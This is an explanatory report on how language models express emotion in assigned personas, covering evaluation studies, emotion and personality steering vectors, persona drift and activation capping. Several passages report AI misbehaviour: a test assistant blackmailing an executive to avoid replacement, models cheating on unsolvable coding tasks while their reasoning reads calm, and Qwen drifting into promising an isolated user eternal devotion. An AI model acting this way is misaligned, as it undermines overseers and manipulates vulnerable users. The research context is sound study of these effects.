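The Big Five scores made a clearer difference when the models had to explain an emotion. In this test, the models were told what a reader had felt and had to say why. Reviewers compared three explanations from each model: one based on the reader's Big Five scores, one based on the reader's Myers-Briggs type, and one based only on the text. For GPT-5.1, they chose the Big Five version as the most consistent with the person 78.8% of the time. But the model didn't have to predict the emotion, and an explanation that mentions someone's personality has an obvious advantage when reviewers judge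 whether it fits that person. A developer who finds Denise's replies plausible is making the same kind of judgement. It is harder to tell whether people like her would have reacted that way.

### Why the errors go both ways

The wording of the role probably matters, but it doesn't explain much of the evidence so far. The *Friends* descriptions emphasise good qualities and the patient scripts list symptoms, which fits the direction of the errors, but nobody has given one character both a flattering and a bleak description and compared each version with people. Smaller changes in wording made little difference. In the villain study, scores were almost the same whether the prompt began "You are" or "You are playing". In *PsyPlay*, removing the trait labels lowered GPT-3.5's success with negative traits from 61.6% to 59.0%, and removing the life experience lowered it only to 61.4%. The life experience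 was very short, so a fuller backstory could have a larger effect.

The task seems to matter more than the model, because the same model can make both errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash sounded too distressed as a patient, yet it rated engaging emotions too highly when it answered the survey as a European American. A general preference for pleasant emotions can't explain both results. A clinician keeps asking about symptoms, so most of a patient's replies concern something unpleasant. A conversation about someone's problems, by contrast, invites reassurance. But the patient study classified written replies and the survey collected ratings, which may explain part of the difference.

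Results vary by model even when the task and prompts stay the same. In the patient study, the gap in neutral replies ranged from 10.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 27.8 for Mixtral. GPT-3.5 and Higgs had opposite strengths on the same *PsyPlay* roles and topics.

The people in the comparison also affect what counts as an error. The patients played by models seemed too distressed compared with actors, who had no reason to be frightened by a cough. Real patients might be more afraid than the actors, so some of the models' extra distress could be accurate. *Friends* has a similar problem, because comedy writers give characters stronger and more frequent reactions than most people have. A model that seems too mild for Joey might be about right for an ordinary man with his personality.

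*Feel the Difference?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared machine-written therapy sessions with 58 sessions from public video sites that featured real clients instead of actors, using a word list to score valence, arousal and dominance. The machine-written sessions were higher in arousal on average, but arousal varied much more within the real ones. This suggests that models can sound too emotional even compared with real clients, though people who let others watch their therapy may not be typical.

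The rise and fall of emotion in the machine-written sessions barely matched that in the real sessions, but the real sessions barely matched one another either. Two people with the same problem can have very different conversations about it, so a low match with one person doesn't show that a character is unrealistic. The machine-written sessions matched one another slightly more than the real ones did, which is a better reason for concern.

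Denise isn't based on a real person, so her developer would have to choose a comparison group. Several writers could answer the same 40 messages in character as Denise, or people who have lost a brother or sister could answer them as themselves. The writers' replies would show how readers might expect her to sound, while the bereaved people's replies would show how someone with her loss actually writes. If the group's replies ranged from brisk to tearful, either kind of reply from Denise could be realistic, but tearful replies to all 40 messages would not be.

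## What happens inside the model when it expresses an emotion?

A reply can show that Denise sounds sad, but not how her backstory made her sound that way. To find out, researchers examine the numbers a model computes as it produces each token. They have found patterns in these numbers that correspond to emotions and personality traits, and changing those patterns can change what the model writes. This suggests how a persona prompt could affect the tone of a reply, although nobody has traced a backstory's effect through the model from start to finish.

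### How a direction can stand for sadness

A chat model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations (4,608 of them in Gemma 2 27B). We can treat each list as a point in space, so a change in the numbers has a direction as well as a size. If sad texts consistently shift the activations in one direction, that direction can stand for sadness.

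A common way to find the direction is to subtract one average from another. Suppose a model had only two numbers per token, which averaged (3, 1) for sad stories and (1, 2) for stories about all emotions. The sadness vector v would be:

> v = (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1)

To measure the sadness in new text, researchers multiply its activations by v, number by number, and add the results. Activations of (1, 4) would score 1 × 2 + 4 × (−1) = −2. Researchers can also add the vector to the activations h while the model is writing, which they call steering:

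> h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength. With α = 1, (1, 4) becomes (3, 3) and the sadness score rises from −2 to 3. If the text then becomes sadder, the direction can influence what the model writes, not just accompany sad text. Directions can also represent other things, such as how far a model has moved from its default character, which is the subject of *The Assistant Axis* (2026).

### 171 emotions in Claude

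Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such directions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words, 205,200 stories in all. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through actions, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances.

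The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations for each emotion from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. They subtracted the average across all emotions from each emotion's average. They also removed the main activation patterns that appeared in emotionless dialogues, which left one "emotion vector" per emotion word.

Because these vectors were built from stories that imply an emotion without naming it, they might detect sadness in Denise's backstory even though it never calls her sad. The vectors did respond to implied emotion in new text. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Just before the reply, the "terrified" vector was much more active if the dose was 8,000 mg than if it was 1,000 mg, although a word list would have scored the two messages as equally cheerful.

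The vectors also had a structure similar to human ratings of emotion. The main dimension along which they varied correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.81, and the second dimension correlated with ratings of arousal at 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since even simple representations of the emotion words might have a similar structure.

### Steering the tone, and more than the tone

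Steering with these vectors changed the tone of Claude's replies. In one example, a user believes that their paintings predict disasters:

| Steering | Claude's reply |
|---|---|
| None | Politely explains coincidence and suggests a test |
| More "loving" | Calls the paintings "a profound gift of presence and love made visible" |
| Less "loving" | Raises similar doubts more bluntly |
| Less "calm" | Swears and tells the user in capitals to see a psychiatrist |

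Adding emotion vectors to the model's activations also changed what it did. In a test scenario, an email assistant learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding "calm" lowered it to 0%. Both additions were small, at 5% of the typical size of the activations.

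The emotion didn't always show in the text. On programming tasks that had no honest solution, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers suppressed the "desperate" vector and about 70% when they amplified it. In one amplified example, the model's reasoning still read as calm and methodical. Suppressing "calm" led to a similar amount of cheating, but with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." If Denise's developer measured only the vectors, they could therefore conclude that she was distressed when no customer would notice.

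### Whose emotion is it?

When a user is thrilled about a promotion and Denise is reminded of Colin, the conversation involves two people's emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point. They used eight prompts where the user's emotion should differ from the assistant's, and compared the vectors at the end of the user's message, just before the reply and during the reply. Activity during the reply correlated more strongly with activity just before it (0.87) than with activity at the end of the user's message (0.59). The "loving" vector rose before the reply in every case, even when the user was complaining about the assistant.

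The researchers then generated dialogues in which the two speakers had different emotions. The model used one set of directions for the person speaking and another, almost unrelated set for the other person. Neither set was specific to the user or the assistant, and the results were similar when the speakers were called "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model can therefore probably use the same emotion representations for Denise as for everyone else, and her prompt only has to activate them.

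The researchers found no convincing evidence of a mood that stays active throughout a conversation. In one test, each dialogue began with a description of a character's emotional state, which is similar to a backstory. They then used a classifier to identify the emotion from the model's activations while the character talked. On neutral topics, it chose correctly among 15 emotions 39% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotion, so it may have learned quirks of the training dialogues.

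The model may instead draw on the earlier text when an emotion becomes relevant. When a prompt described two people with different emotions, mentioning one of them again later reactivated that person's emotion. Denise's sadness might likewise be absent while she explains a bus route and return when a user mentions a brother.

Post-training also made the vectors for "brooding", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and those for "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" less active. Sofroniew and colleagues found this by giving the same prompts to the pre-trained and post-trained versions of Claude and measuring the vectors just before the reply. When a user called the model basically perfect, the pre-trained version gave a flattered reply, but the post-trained one replied that such praise "makes me a bit uncomfortable".

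This is consistent with the finding that chat models often write more cheerfully than people. The comparison is between two versions of Claude, so the post-trained version could be gloomier than the pre-trained one and still more cheerful than a typical person. Other companies' training may also have different effects. For example, post-training made Gemma 3 more easily frustrated.

None of these findings shows that a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean behaviour that resembles that of a person experiencing an emotion and is partly caused by internal representations. They leave open whether the model experiences anything when it behaves this way. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect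 the performance. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg, 2026) questions how well even the word "functional" fits. It argues that emotions in people and animals reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas Claude's representations influence its output without doing this.

### The same method in Gemma

Researchers outside Anthropic can't examine Claude's activations, so several have tried the method on models with public parameters. *Gemotions*, a project using Gemma 4 31B, repeated the search for vectors and the blackmail experiment. Valence was the main difference between emotions at all 11 layers it examined. The second separated hostile from peaceful emotions, which doesn't match arousal well.

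The steering results were much weaker than Anthropic's:

| Steering | Blackmail rate in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Less "calm" | 91% |
| More "desperate" | 89% |
| None | 86% |
| More "calm" | 82% |

Anthropic's results would predict this order, and *Gemotions* treats it as evidence that the vectors influence behaviour. But no condition differs from the unsteered model by more than five runs. Even if steering had no effect, a single comparison would show a gap as large as 91% versus 82% about 6% of the time. The high starting rate also left little room for an increase. The project stored the model's parameters at reduced precision to run it on a consumer graphics card, which may also have affected the results.

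Evidence for the structure of the vectors is stronger. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, followed Anthropic's published steps on Gemma 2 27B, using new stories written by Claude. The correlation with human valence ratings was 0.72. Because this version of Gemma had no post-training, the result suggests that models learn much of their emotional structure from human writing before assistant training.

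Arousal was less reliable. Its correlation with human ratings reached 0.67, about the same as in Claude, but only in later layers and with all 171 emotions, so Hollowell doesn't count the result as replicated. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found that the arousal correlation also depended on which model wrote the stories. They tested two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Apertus 8B, on stories written by each model. The highest arousal correlations were 0.41 and 0.45 with Gemma's stories, but at most 0.21 with Apertus's. For valence, the best layers reached 0.83 in Gemma and 0.76 in Apertus. A researcher could therefore use these vectors to tell a sad Denise from a happy one more reliably than an anxious Denise from a gloomy one.

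The vectors are also better at finding emotional passages than at finding the words responsible. Hollowell ran them over 47,274 documents and found that 90 of the 171 vectors were most active on a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". Among the documents that activated the vectors most, 148 contained the emotion word itself, but activation peaked on that word in only nine. A developer therefore can't rely on the highest-scoring token to identify which sentence in a backstory makes Denise sad.

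Neither Hollowell nor van der Ben and colleagues tried steering. Research on personality provides better evidence that directions can change the character of open models' replies.

### Personality without a persona prompt

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found activation directions for the high and low ends of each Big Five trait. For each end, a language model wrote 40 questions and five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair to bring out the trait and one to suppress it. The researchers had Qwen2.5 7B answer half of the questions under both kinds of prompt, then took the difference between the average activations under each. The resulting vector captures the average effect of a trait instruction, so they could add it to the model's activations later in place of the instruction.

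They tested the vectors on the other 20 questions. GPT-4.1-mini scored how strongly the replies showed each trait, from 0 to 100:

| Trait vector | α = −1 | No steering | α = +1 | α = +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Adding nervousness changed the model a lot, but adding calm or compassion changed it little because it already had both traits. Similarly, instructions to be anxious had a much larger effect on GPT-5.2 than instructions to be kind. Self-interest remained low even with strong steering, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training.

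The vectors can also be combined. Adding "outgoing" and "compassionate" raised scores for both extraversion and agreeableness, while subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. To adapt to a conversation, the model first reads the character's profile and the user's message, then chooses a strength from −2 to +2 for each trait. The software ignores strengths between −0.5 and +0.5 and adds up the rest:

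> v = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α₅v₅

In an invented example, a colleague asks Denise to swap shifts. The model assigns +1.5 to neuroticism, −0.8 to extraversion, +0.3 to conscientiousness and 0 to the other two traits. The conscientiousness value is too small to count, so the software ignores it and adds 1.5 × neuroticism − 0.8 × extraversion to the activations while the model generates Denise's reply.

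Feng and colleagues tested this on 100 conversations with eight scenarios each. In one, food truck owner Marcus Johnson is supposed to sound overwhelmed when someone invites him to join a local association. Without steering, Marcus thanks them and says he is "dealing with a bit of a crunch right now". With steering, he begins "Yeah, yeah, I hear you" and complains about a broken generator and a health inspector. He sounds more stressed, although the system produced the change by lowering conscientiousness rather than adding a stress vector.

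Both versions of Marcus had a persona profile, so the example shows what steering adds to a persona. Across six models, judges preferred the steered replies in 73% to 91% of comparisons. However, the steered model also analysed the situation before replying. An unsteered model that first considered how Marcus would feel might have improved too.

Written descriptions can have almost as strong an effect as steering. In another test of Llama 3 8B, the steered model averaged 9.79 out of 10 for neuroticism, compared with 9.54 for a trait description written by a language model and 7.18 for a one-adjective prompt. Steering is useful for setting the strength of a trait precisely, but a developer who only wants Denise to sound anxious can get most of the effect from a well-written description.

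### Different situations, different neurons

A fixed trait vector pushes the model in the same direction whatever the user is talking about. In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to make steering depend on the situation. They worked with individual neurons, the small units inside each layer. They sorted questions into 30 topics and recorded, for each topic, which neurons were active at least 10 percentage points more often under a prompt for one end of a trait than under a prompt for the other.

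Given a new question, their system, IRIS, compares the model's activity with the stored patterns and gives more weight to similar topics. With only two stored topics and similarities of 0.8 and 0.2, the weights would be about 65% and 35%. IRIS then increases the activity of each relevant neuron:

> n′ = n + Σₜ eₜ × γ × a × f(ΔP)

Here n is the neuron's current activity, eₜ is the weight of topic t, and γ sets the overall strength. The value a is near the top of the neuron's previous range, which limits the size of the change. The last term, f(ΔP), is larger for neurons that responded more strongly to the trait prompts. IRIS also switches off some neurons associated with the opposite trait.

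On a new test that covered all 30 topics, IRIS averaged 9.59 out of 10 for neuroticism, compared with 8.98 for a written trait description and 8.42 for a simple prompt. The gap was smaller across all five traits, where IRIS averaged 9.26 and the written description 9.10. When five people ranked replies from four methods, they put IRIS first 35% of the time and the written description first 29% of the time. IRIS was somewhat better, but it needs access to the model's neurons. Strong steering can also make a model worse at following instructions. For example, a character with very low openness may refuse to talk.

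The topic still affected the result, with neuroticism weakest on questions about history and nostalgia. Wei and colleagues attribute this to factual topics drawing calmer replies. The finding rests on about three questions, because the 90 questions for each trait were spread over 30 topics. If the pattern holds, Denise might sound least anxious when reminiscing, even though her backstory is about the past.

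### From a backstory to a reply

Together, these experiments suggest that a persona prompt changes the model's activations so that some emotion representations are more active just before and during the reply, and that these representations shape the expressed emotion by making some words more likely than others. The evidence is strongest for trait instructions, because *PERSONA* built its vectors from the effects of such instructions, and adding the vectors reproduced the traits.

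*Many Are My Names* looked at what changes inside Gemma 3 4B when it answers emotional messages as one of four characters, including Jane, an English teacher, and Jamy, a janitor. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler directions called features. In the middle of the network, Jane had features for a friendly tone and Jamy had features for a gritty one. But a feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and every character.

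These characters seem to add their own tone to the assistant's habits without replacing them. If Denise works the same way, she might comfort a user in a dry Hull voice even when her backstory suggests she would change the subject. The experiment used only one-line descriptions, though, and a detailed life history might suppress more of the assistant's habits.

No study here traced a backstory's effect through a long dialogue. To do that, researchers could run Denise's prompt with Colin dead and with him alive, and measure the "sad" vector before each reply. They could then subtract that vector when running the bereaved version. If Denise began to sound as she does when Colin is alive, the vector would account for much of the backstory's effect. If she still sounded bereaved, the model would have to be conveying the loss in some other way, perhaps through the memories she mentions.

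## Does an emotional character last through a long conversation?

Denise's prompt stays in the model's context for the whole conversation, but by the hundredth exchange it may be 150 words among tens of thousands, and her tone could gradually change. Researchers use the term persona drift for a gradual move away from an assigned character or from the default assistant. The evidence suggests that assigned characters fade toward the default, and that they fade faster when the user wants practical help. But a model can still describe its character correctly after the character has weakened in its ordinary replies.

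### Three ways Denise could change

Suppose a model is playing Denise, who starts an evening's chat subdued and sounds cheerful 80 messages later. The model may have stopped using her backstory, so that she no longer mentions Colin when the user asks about her family. It may still mention Colin when asked but answer everything else in the default assistant's voice. Or Denise may have cheered up because she and the user have spent an hour planning a visit to Kerry, in which case staying gloomy would be a mistake.

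Asking a character about itself tests only whether the model can describe that character. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) therefore distinguishes a simulated student's answers about itself from what observers find in its conversation. It also distinguishes drift within a conversation from variation between conversations. A character could keep the same tone throughout each conversation but be gloomy in one and brisk in the next.

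An emotional change with a good reason is harder to score, because the judge has to consider what has happened. *Sentipolis* (2026), which simulates groups of emotional characters, has its judge check whether each emotion suits the situation and the character, and whether its strength suits the event. In *PERSONA*, Feng and colleagues planned emotional changes into their test conversations, including one from stressed, frustrated and complaining to relieved and optimistic. A measure that rewarded a constant tone would penalise a model for following that sequence.

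### A hundred rounds in character

In *Persistent Personas* (December 2025), Pedro Henrique Luz de Araujo and colleagues had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the pregnant teenager Juno MacGuff. The models were two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each one-paragraph character description combined personality with a summary of the character's story, so it was closer to Denise's backstory than to a trait instruction. The models also had the same conversations without a persona.

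Each conversation lasted just over 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of the real conversations in WildChat. In half of them, the user interviewed the character with questions such as "What is a fear you've overcome?" In the other half, the user asked mostly practical or general questions taken from real chats, such as a request for a shortbread recipe.

An LLM judge rated the replies from 1 to 5 for knowledge of the character's background, for style and for staying in role. All three ratings fell over time. In the interviews, they were clearly below their starting level only in the final rounds. In the practical conversations, they had dropped by round 7 and never recovered. The researchers used only two question orders, so an awkward question could explain a dip at one point, but not a decline lasting more than 90 rounds.

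A request for a shortbread recipe gives a model playing a vampire little chance to show the character, so the practical conversations could have made personas seem to fade more than they did. The researchers therefore also asked the same test questions at ten points in each conversation. The characters' Big Five profiles still moved away from their reference profiles and toward those of the same model without a persona. Software also found 41% fewer word patterns distinguishing replies with a persona from those without one after the full conversations than at the start. After 102 rounds of interview, Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, answered a question about crack cocaine with "I am programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant."

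The characters therefore faded toward the default assistant rather than becoming erratic. The researchers suggest that the persona description has less effect as the conversation grows. They didn't test this explanation, but they could rule out that the description had been cut off, because even the longest conversations fit within the amount of text each model can process at once. Larger models kept their characters better, though they also drifted.

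None of these results measures emotion separately. The style rating combines tone with personality and values, and the published profile comparison averages neuroticism with the other four traits. A character could stop using its catchphrases without any change of mood. The judge's ratings of the conversations were also approximate. They matched one researcher's ratings exactly in 64% of a sample and were within one point in 94%.

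If Denise is a companion whom users ask about her life, their questions will keep prompting the model to express her character, but if she mostly helps with spreadsheets, the character could start to fade within ten messages.

### Steady answers, fading expression

This seems to conflict with ANIMASK, where Zhang and colleagues found that characters described themselves consistently to the end of their stories. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) show how both results can be true in *Stable Personas*. They gave seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, personas with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, and also ran the models without a persona. Each model then talked for 18 turns with a partner who listened and asked simple, neutral questions.

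At turns 6, 12 and 18, the model rated its own symptoms on a questionnaire, and three LLM judges rated them from the conversation. Both scales ran from 0 to 36. The table shows the average change from turn 6 to turn 18:

| Persona | Model's rating of itself | Judges' rating of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| High symptoms | +0.20 | −3.50 |
| Moderate symptoms | 0.00 | −2.40 |
| Low symptoms | +0.18 | +0.19 |

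The models kept reporting the symptoms but showed them less. The drop in the judges' ratings for the high-symptom persona ranged from 1.6 points for Claude to 5.5 for GPT-5.1. At each check, the judges rated the whole conversation so far, so their ratings at turn 18 still reflected the early turns. The drop may have been larger in the later turns alone. However, the judges agreed less with one another as the conversations went on, so the later ratings are less certain.

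Even without a persona, models' self-descriptions were a poor guide to the symptoms in their writing. In a separate test with single pieces of writing, these models gave themselves an average of 14.7 points for symptoms, while the judges gave their text only 2.2.

Self-descriptions may last because a questionnaire item asks about the character directly, which gives the model an obvious reason to use the persona prompt. The model can answer a neutral question about someone's day without using the prompt. Sofroniew and colleagues found something similar inside Claude, where the representation of a person's emotion became active again when the text returned to that person.

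But self-descriptions can eventually drift. In *Persistent Personas*, the characters moved toward the default even when they answered questions about their personality. Its conversations were more than five times as long as those in Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' study, and most of its models were smaller. The characters in ANIMASK, by contrast, spent the whole time in scenes about their own lives.

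### Measuring drift inside the model

*The Assistant Axis*, published in January 2026, tracks drift through a model's activations instead of its text. Christina Lu and colleagues studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each model, they found the direction that separates the default assistant from other characters:

1. The model played 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost. It answered 240 questions under each of five prompts per role, which gave 1,200 replies for each.
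2. An LLM judge picked out the replies in which the model fully played the role.
3. The researchers averaged the activations over those replies to get one vector per role.
4. They averaged the activations for the same questions when the model answered as itself, and subtracted the average of the role vectors.

> Assistant Axis = average for the default assistant − average for the roles

The researchers score a reply on the axis the same way as on an emotion vector, and a higher score means the model is in a more assistant-like state. The axis was close to the main direction along which the roles differed, so resemblance to the assistant seems to be a basic distinction between characters in all three models.

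In Qwen, traits such as "grounded" and "flexible" lay toward the assistant end of the axis, and "dramatic" and "enigmatic" lay toward the other end. But a persona's position on the axis doesn't show which emotion it expresses. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, and a grieving bus driver could be as far away as a cheerful one.

To study drift, the researchers ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with no system prompt and another model playing the user. The models stayed close to the assistant end when the user wanted help with coding or writing. They moved steadily away from it when the user talked through emotional problems, as in therapy, or pressed the model about its own nature. This happened in all three models and with three different models playing the user.

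The change could also be emotional. In one conversation, a user confided in Qwen and became increasingly isolated, and Qwen gradually began making promises such as "I will be with you forever", although no one had prompted it to adopt a devoted persona.

In a statistical model, the content of the user's latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. A model's position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on where it was a turn earlier, although the user's message also reflects the conversation so far. Requests for practical instructions kept the models near the assistant end, while admissions of vulnerability and requests for a particular literary voice moved them away from it.

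The user's needs could explain much of both these results and the apparently opposite ones in *Persistent Personas*, where assigned characters moved toward the default. Someone asking for a recipe needs an assistant, while someone making a confession needs a confidant. Length must matter too, because even the interviews about a character's own life eventually weakened the character. An evening of practical questions would probably make Denise more like the assistant. A user who talks about their troubles might keep the model far from the assistant, but Denise could still change from a dry bus driver into a devoted confidant.

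### Activation capping and its possible cost

Lu and colleagues also developed a way to limit drift, called activation capping. Whenever the model's score on the axis falls below a threshold, the software raises it to the threshold:

> h′ = h − v × min(score − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ (tau) is the threshold. The score is the position of h along v. If τ is 5 and the score is 2, the minimum is −3, so the software adds 3v and the score becomes 5. If the score is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The researchers set the threshold near the default assistant's typical score and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

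They then replayed the conversation with the isolated user, keeping the user's messages the same. With the cap, Qwen was still supportive but encouraged the user to connect with other people. The cap did little or no harm to the models' scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The replays are less conclusive than the tests because they cover only a few chosen conversations and the user couldn't respond to the new replies.

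The researchers designed the cap to protect the default assistant, and they didn't measure how well a capped model plays a character that a developer wants. It would probably do this less well than an uncapped model. The average role by definition scores lower on the axis than the assistant, so a threshold near the assistant's typical score would push many characters back toward the assistant. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, steering models toward the assistant end also made them more resistant to role-play prompts.

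A theatrical character would probably lose more of its emotional character than an ordinary one, since dramatic and poetic roles are furthest from the model's usual assistant persona. Denise, the bus driver, might keep her job and her memories but lose some of her bluntness or grief. The test of emotional intelligence wouldn't necessarily detect this, because a model can understand sadness well and still write Denise as cheerful.

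Steering the model away from the assistant isn't a reliable way to strengthen Denise either. When the researchers gave Qwen the role of a debugger and asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen. With mild steering away from the assistant, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with more than a decade of experience. With stronger steering, it called itself C-17 and talked about praying to "the god of the code". A better approach might be to measure the model's typical range of activations as Denise and keep them within it, but nobody appears to have tested this with an emotional character.

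### Where long conversations settle

If Denise fades toward the default, her tone will depend on how the default changes over a long conversation. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied this by having models debate 20 topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, for 20 turns. An attractor is a state that conversations settle into regardless of topic. The prompts told one debater to support a proposal and the other to oppose it, but gave neither a personality. Some debates paired two copies of one model, and others paired different models.

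When a model debated a copy of itself, its final replies on different topics formed a cluster that was distinct from other models' clusters. This suggests that each model has its own way of ending a long conversation. A classifier with the 28 GoEmotions labels also scored the emotion in each message. The table compares the average scores in turns 1–3 with those in turns 18–20:

| Model | Gratitude | Admiration | Neutral |
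|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.01 → 0.18 | 0.06 → 0.16 | 0.36 → 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.01 → 0.11 | 0.06 → 0.21 | 0.41 → 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.01 → 0.10 | 0.05 → 0.10 | 0.57 → 0.46 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.00 → 0.08 | 0.03 → 0.14 | 0.61 → 0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.04 → 0.03 | 0.66 → 0.79 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.03 → 0.02 | 0.71 → 0.86 |

Four models became more grateful and admiring, while Grok and Nemotron became more neutral. Claude's sadness score rose from 0.01 to 0.04, the largest increase of any model. Overall, an LLM judge's positivity score rose from 0.16 to 0.48.

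Some of this warmth probably came from models running out of things to say, since the debates lasted 20 turns whether or not they had more to argue. Social remarks with no argument in them rose from under 2% of GPT-4o mini's content to about 51%. In the debate about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini kept thanking and praising each other. Each compliment prompted another, much as Gemma's earlier frustrated replies made its later ones more frustrated.

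Models also scored 0.31 higher for neutral text, on average, when they debated Nemotron than when they debated copies of themselves. A human user who didn't return the compliments might therefore stop the exchange of praise from building up. If these tendencies carry over to chats with people, a Denise persona that fades would become more grateful on GPT-4o mini and emotionally flatter on Nemotron, even with the same prompt.

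### Emotion turn by turn

No study appears to have measured expressed emotion at every turn of a long conversation with and without an emotional backstory. The closest, *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (Reani, Zhang and Tian, 2026), varied the style of the replies instead. DeepSeek-V3 wrote 100 scripts, each with 100 user messages, about entertainment, finance, medicine or mental health. Three models (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) then answered every script with no added prompt, with a prompt asking for cynical sarcasm, and with a prompt asking for a distant, impersonal manner without empathy. This produced 90,000 replies.

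An LLM judge scored every reply for qualities including negative emotion and empathic language. The user's messages were the same in all three conditions, so a style prompt's effect at each turn is the score with that prompt minus the default score. If the effect shrinks toward zero, the replies are becoming more like the default ones.

Testing both a sarcastic and a cold style helps to distinguish a return to the models' default style from a general change in tone. A return to the default would make the sarcastic replies softer and the cold ones warmer. If the models were only becoming less emotional, the cold replies would stay cold.

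Reani and colleagues treat a return to the default as a sign of how much control a model's provider has over its style. Even a complete turn-by-turn record for these style prompts wouldn't show how quickly a backstory fades, because a style prompt sets the model's manner without giving it a past. Denise's backstory includes events that can become relevant again, so her sadness might return at turn 90 if the user mentions a brother.

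The scripts also prevented users from reacting. A user who noticed that Denise had mentioned an unbooked holiday could ask about it and bring Colin back into the conversation, but a fixed script would move on to the next question.

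## Can a product rely on a persona's emotional behaviour?

Denise could keep the right mood for a hundred messages and still be a poor product if she ignored the developer's rules, agreed with users' mistakes or left people feeling worse. A developer has to check for these problems as well as tone. Researchers have found each of them in models given a role, a style or a warm manner, though seldom in models given a life history.

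### Following instructions in a role

People often give a chat model a role in passing, for example by asking it to answer "as a data scientist". In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected such requests from real conversations and made two versions of each, one with the role and one without. They gave both versions the same one to three rules that a program can check, such as a word count, a forbidden word or a fixed closing phrase. Eight models answered about 1,340 pairs each, and a simulated user continued the conversations for up to five exchanges.

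The table shows how often each model followed all the rules, first without the role and then with it. It also gives two scores out of 5 from an LLM judge, one for expert depth and one for avoiding specific claims, such as statistics or citations, that the conversation doesn't support.

| Model | Followed all rules | Expert depth | Avoided unsupported detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% → 58.3% | 3.45 → 3.83 | 4.88 → 4.93 |
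| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% → 58.0% | 3.26 → 3.25 | 4.78 → 4.73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% → 60.1% | 3.28 → 3.80 | 4.72 → 4.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% → 58.9% | 1.99 → 2.04 | 4.80 → 4.76 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 84.5% → 55.6% | 3.24 → 4.20 | 4.78 → 4.75 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 80.3% → 53.2% | 2.93 → 3.91 | 4.73 → 4.74 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 80.3% → 53.4% | 2.84 → 3.76 | 4.70 → 4.62 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 76.9% → 52.4% | 2.56 → 3.55 | 4.63 → 4.51 |

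All eight models got worse at following rules when given a role, by 17 to 30 percentage points. The models that did best without a role tended to lose the most, and all of them scored between 52% and 60% with one. A developer who picked a model because it followed rules well as a default assistant could lose most of that advantage by giving it a character. Compliance fell more for rules about the body of the reply, such as keywords and word limits, than for rules about its outer form, such as a title.

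Expert depth rose clearly in six models, but the gain was too small to distinguish from chance in Llama and absent in Claude. In one example, a user wanted code to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Without the data scientist role, the model described a generic pipeline; with it, the model added that giving fluids aggressively can be dangerous after a brain injury. The size of the gain also depended on the judge. When four judges scored the same 200 pairs, the improvement was 0.35 in the Qwen judge's scores and 0.05 in Claude Opus 4.8's.

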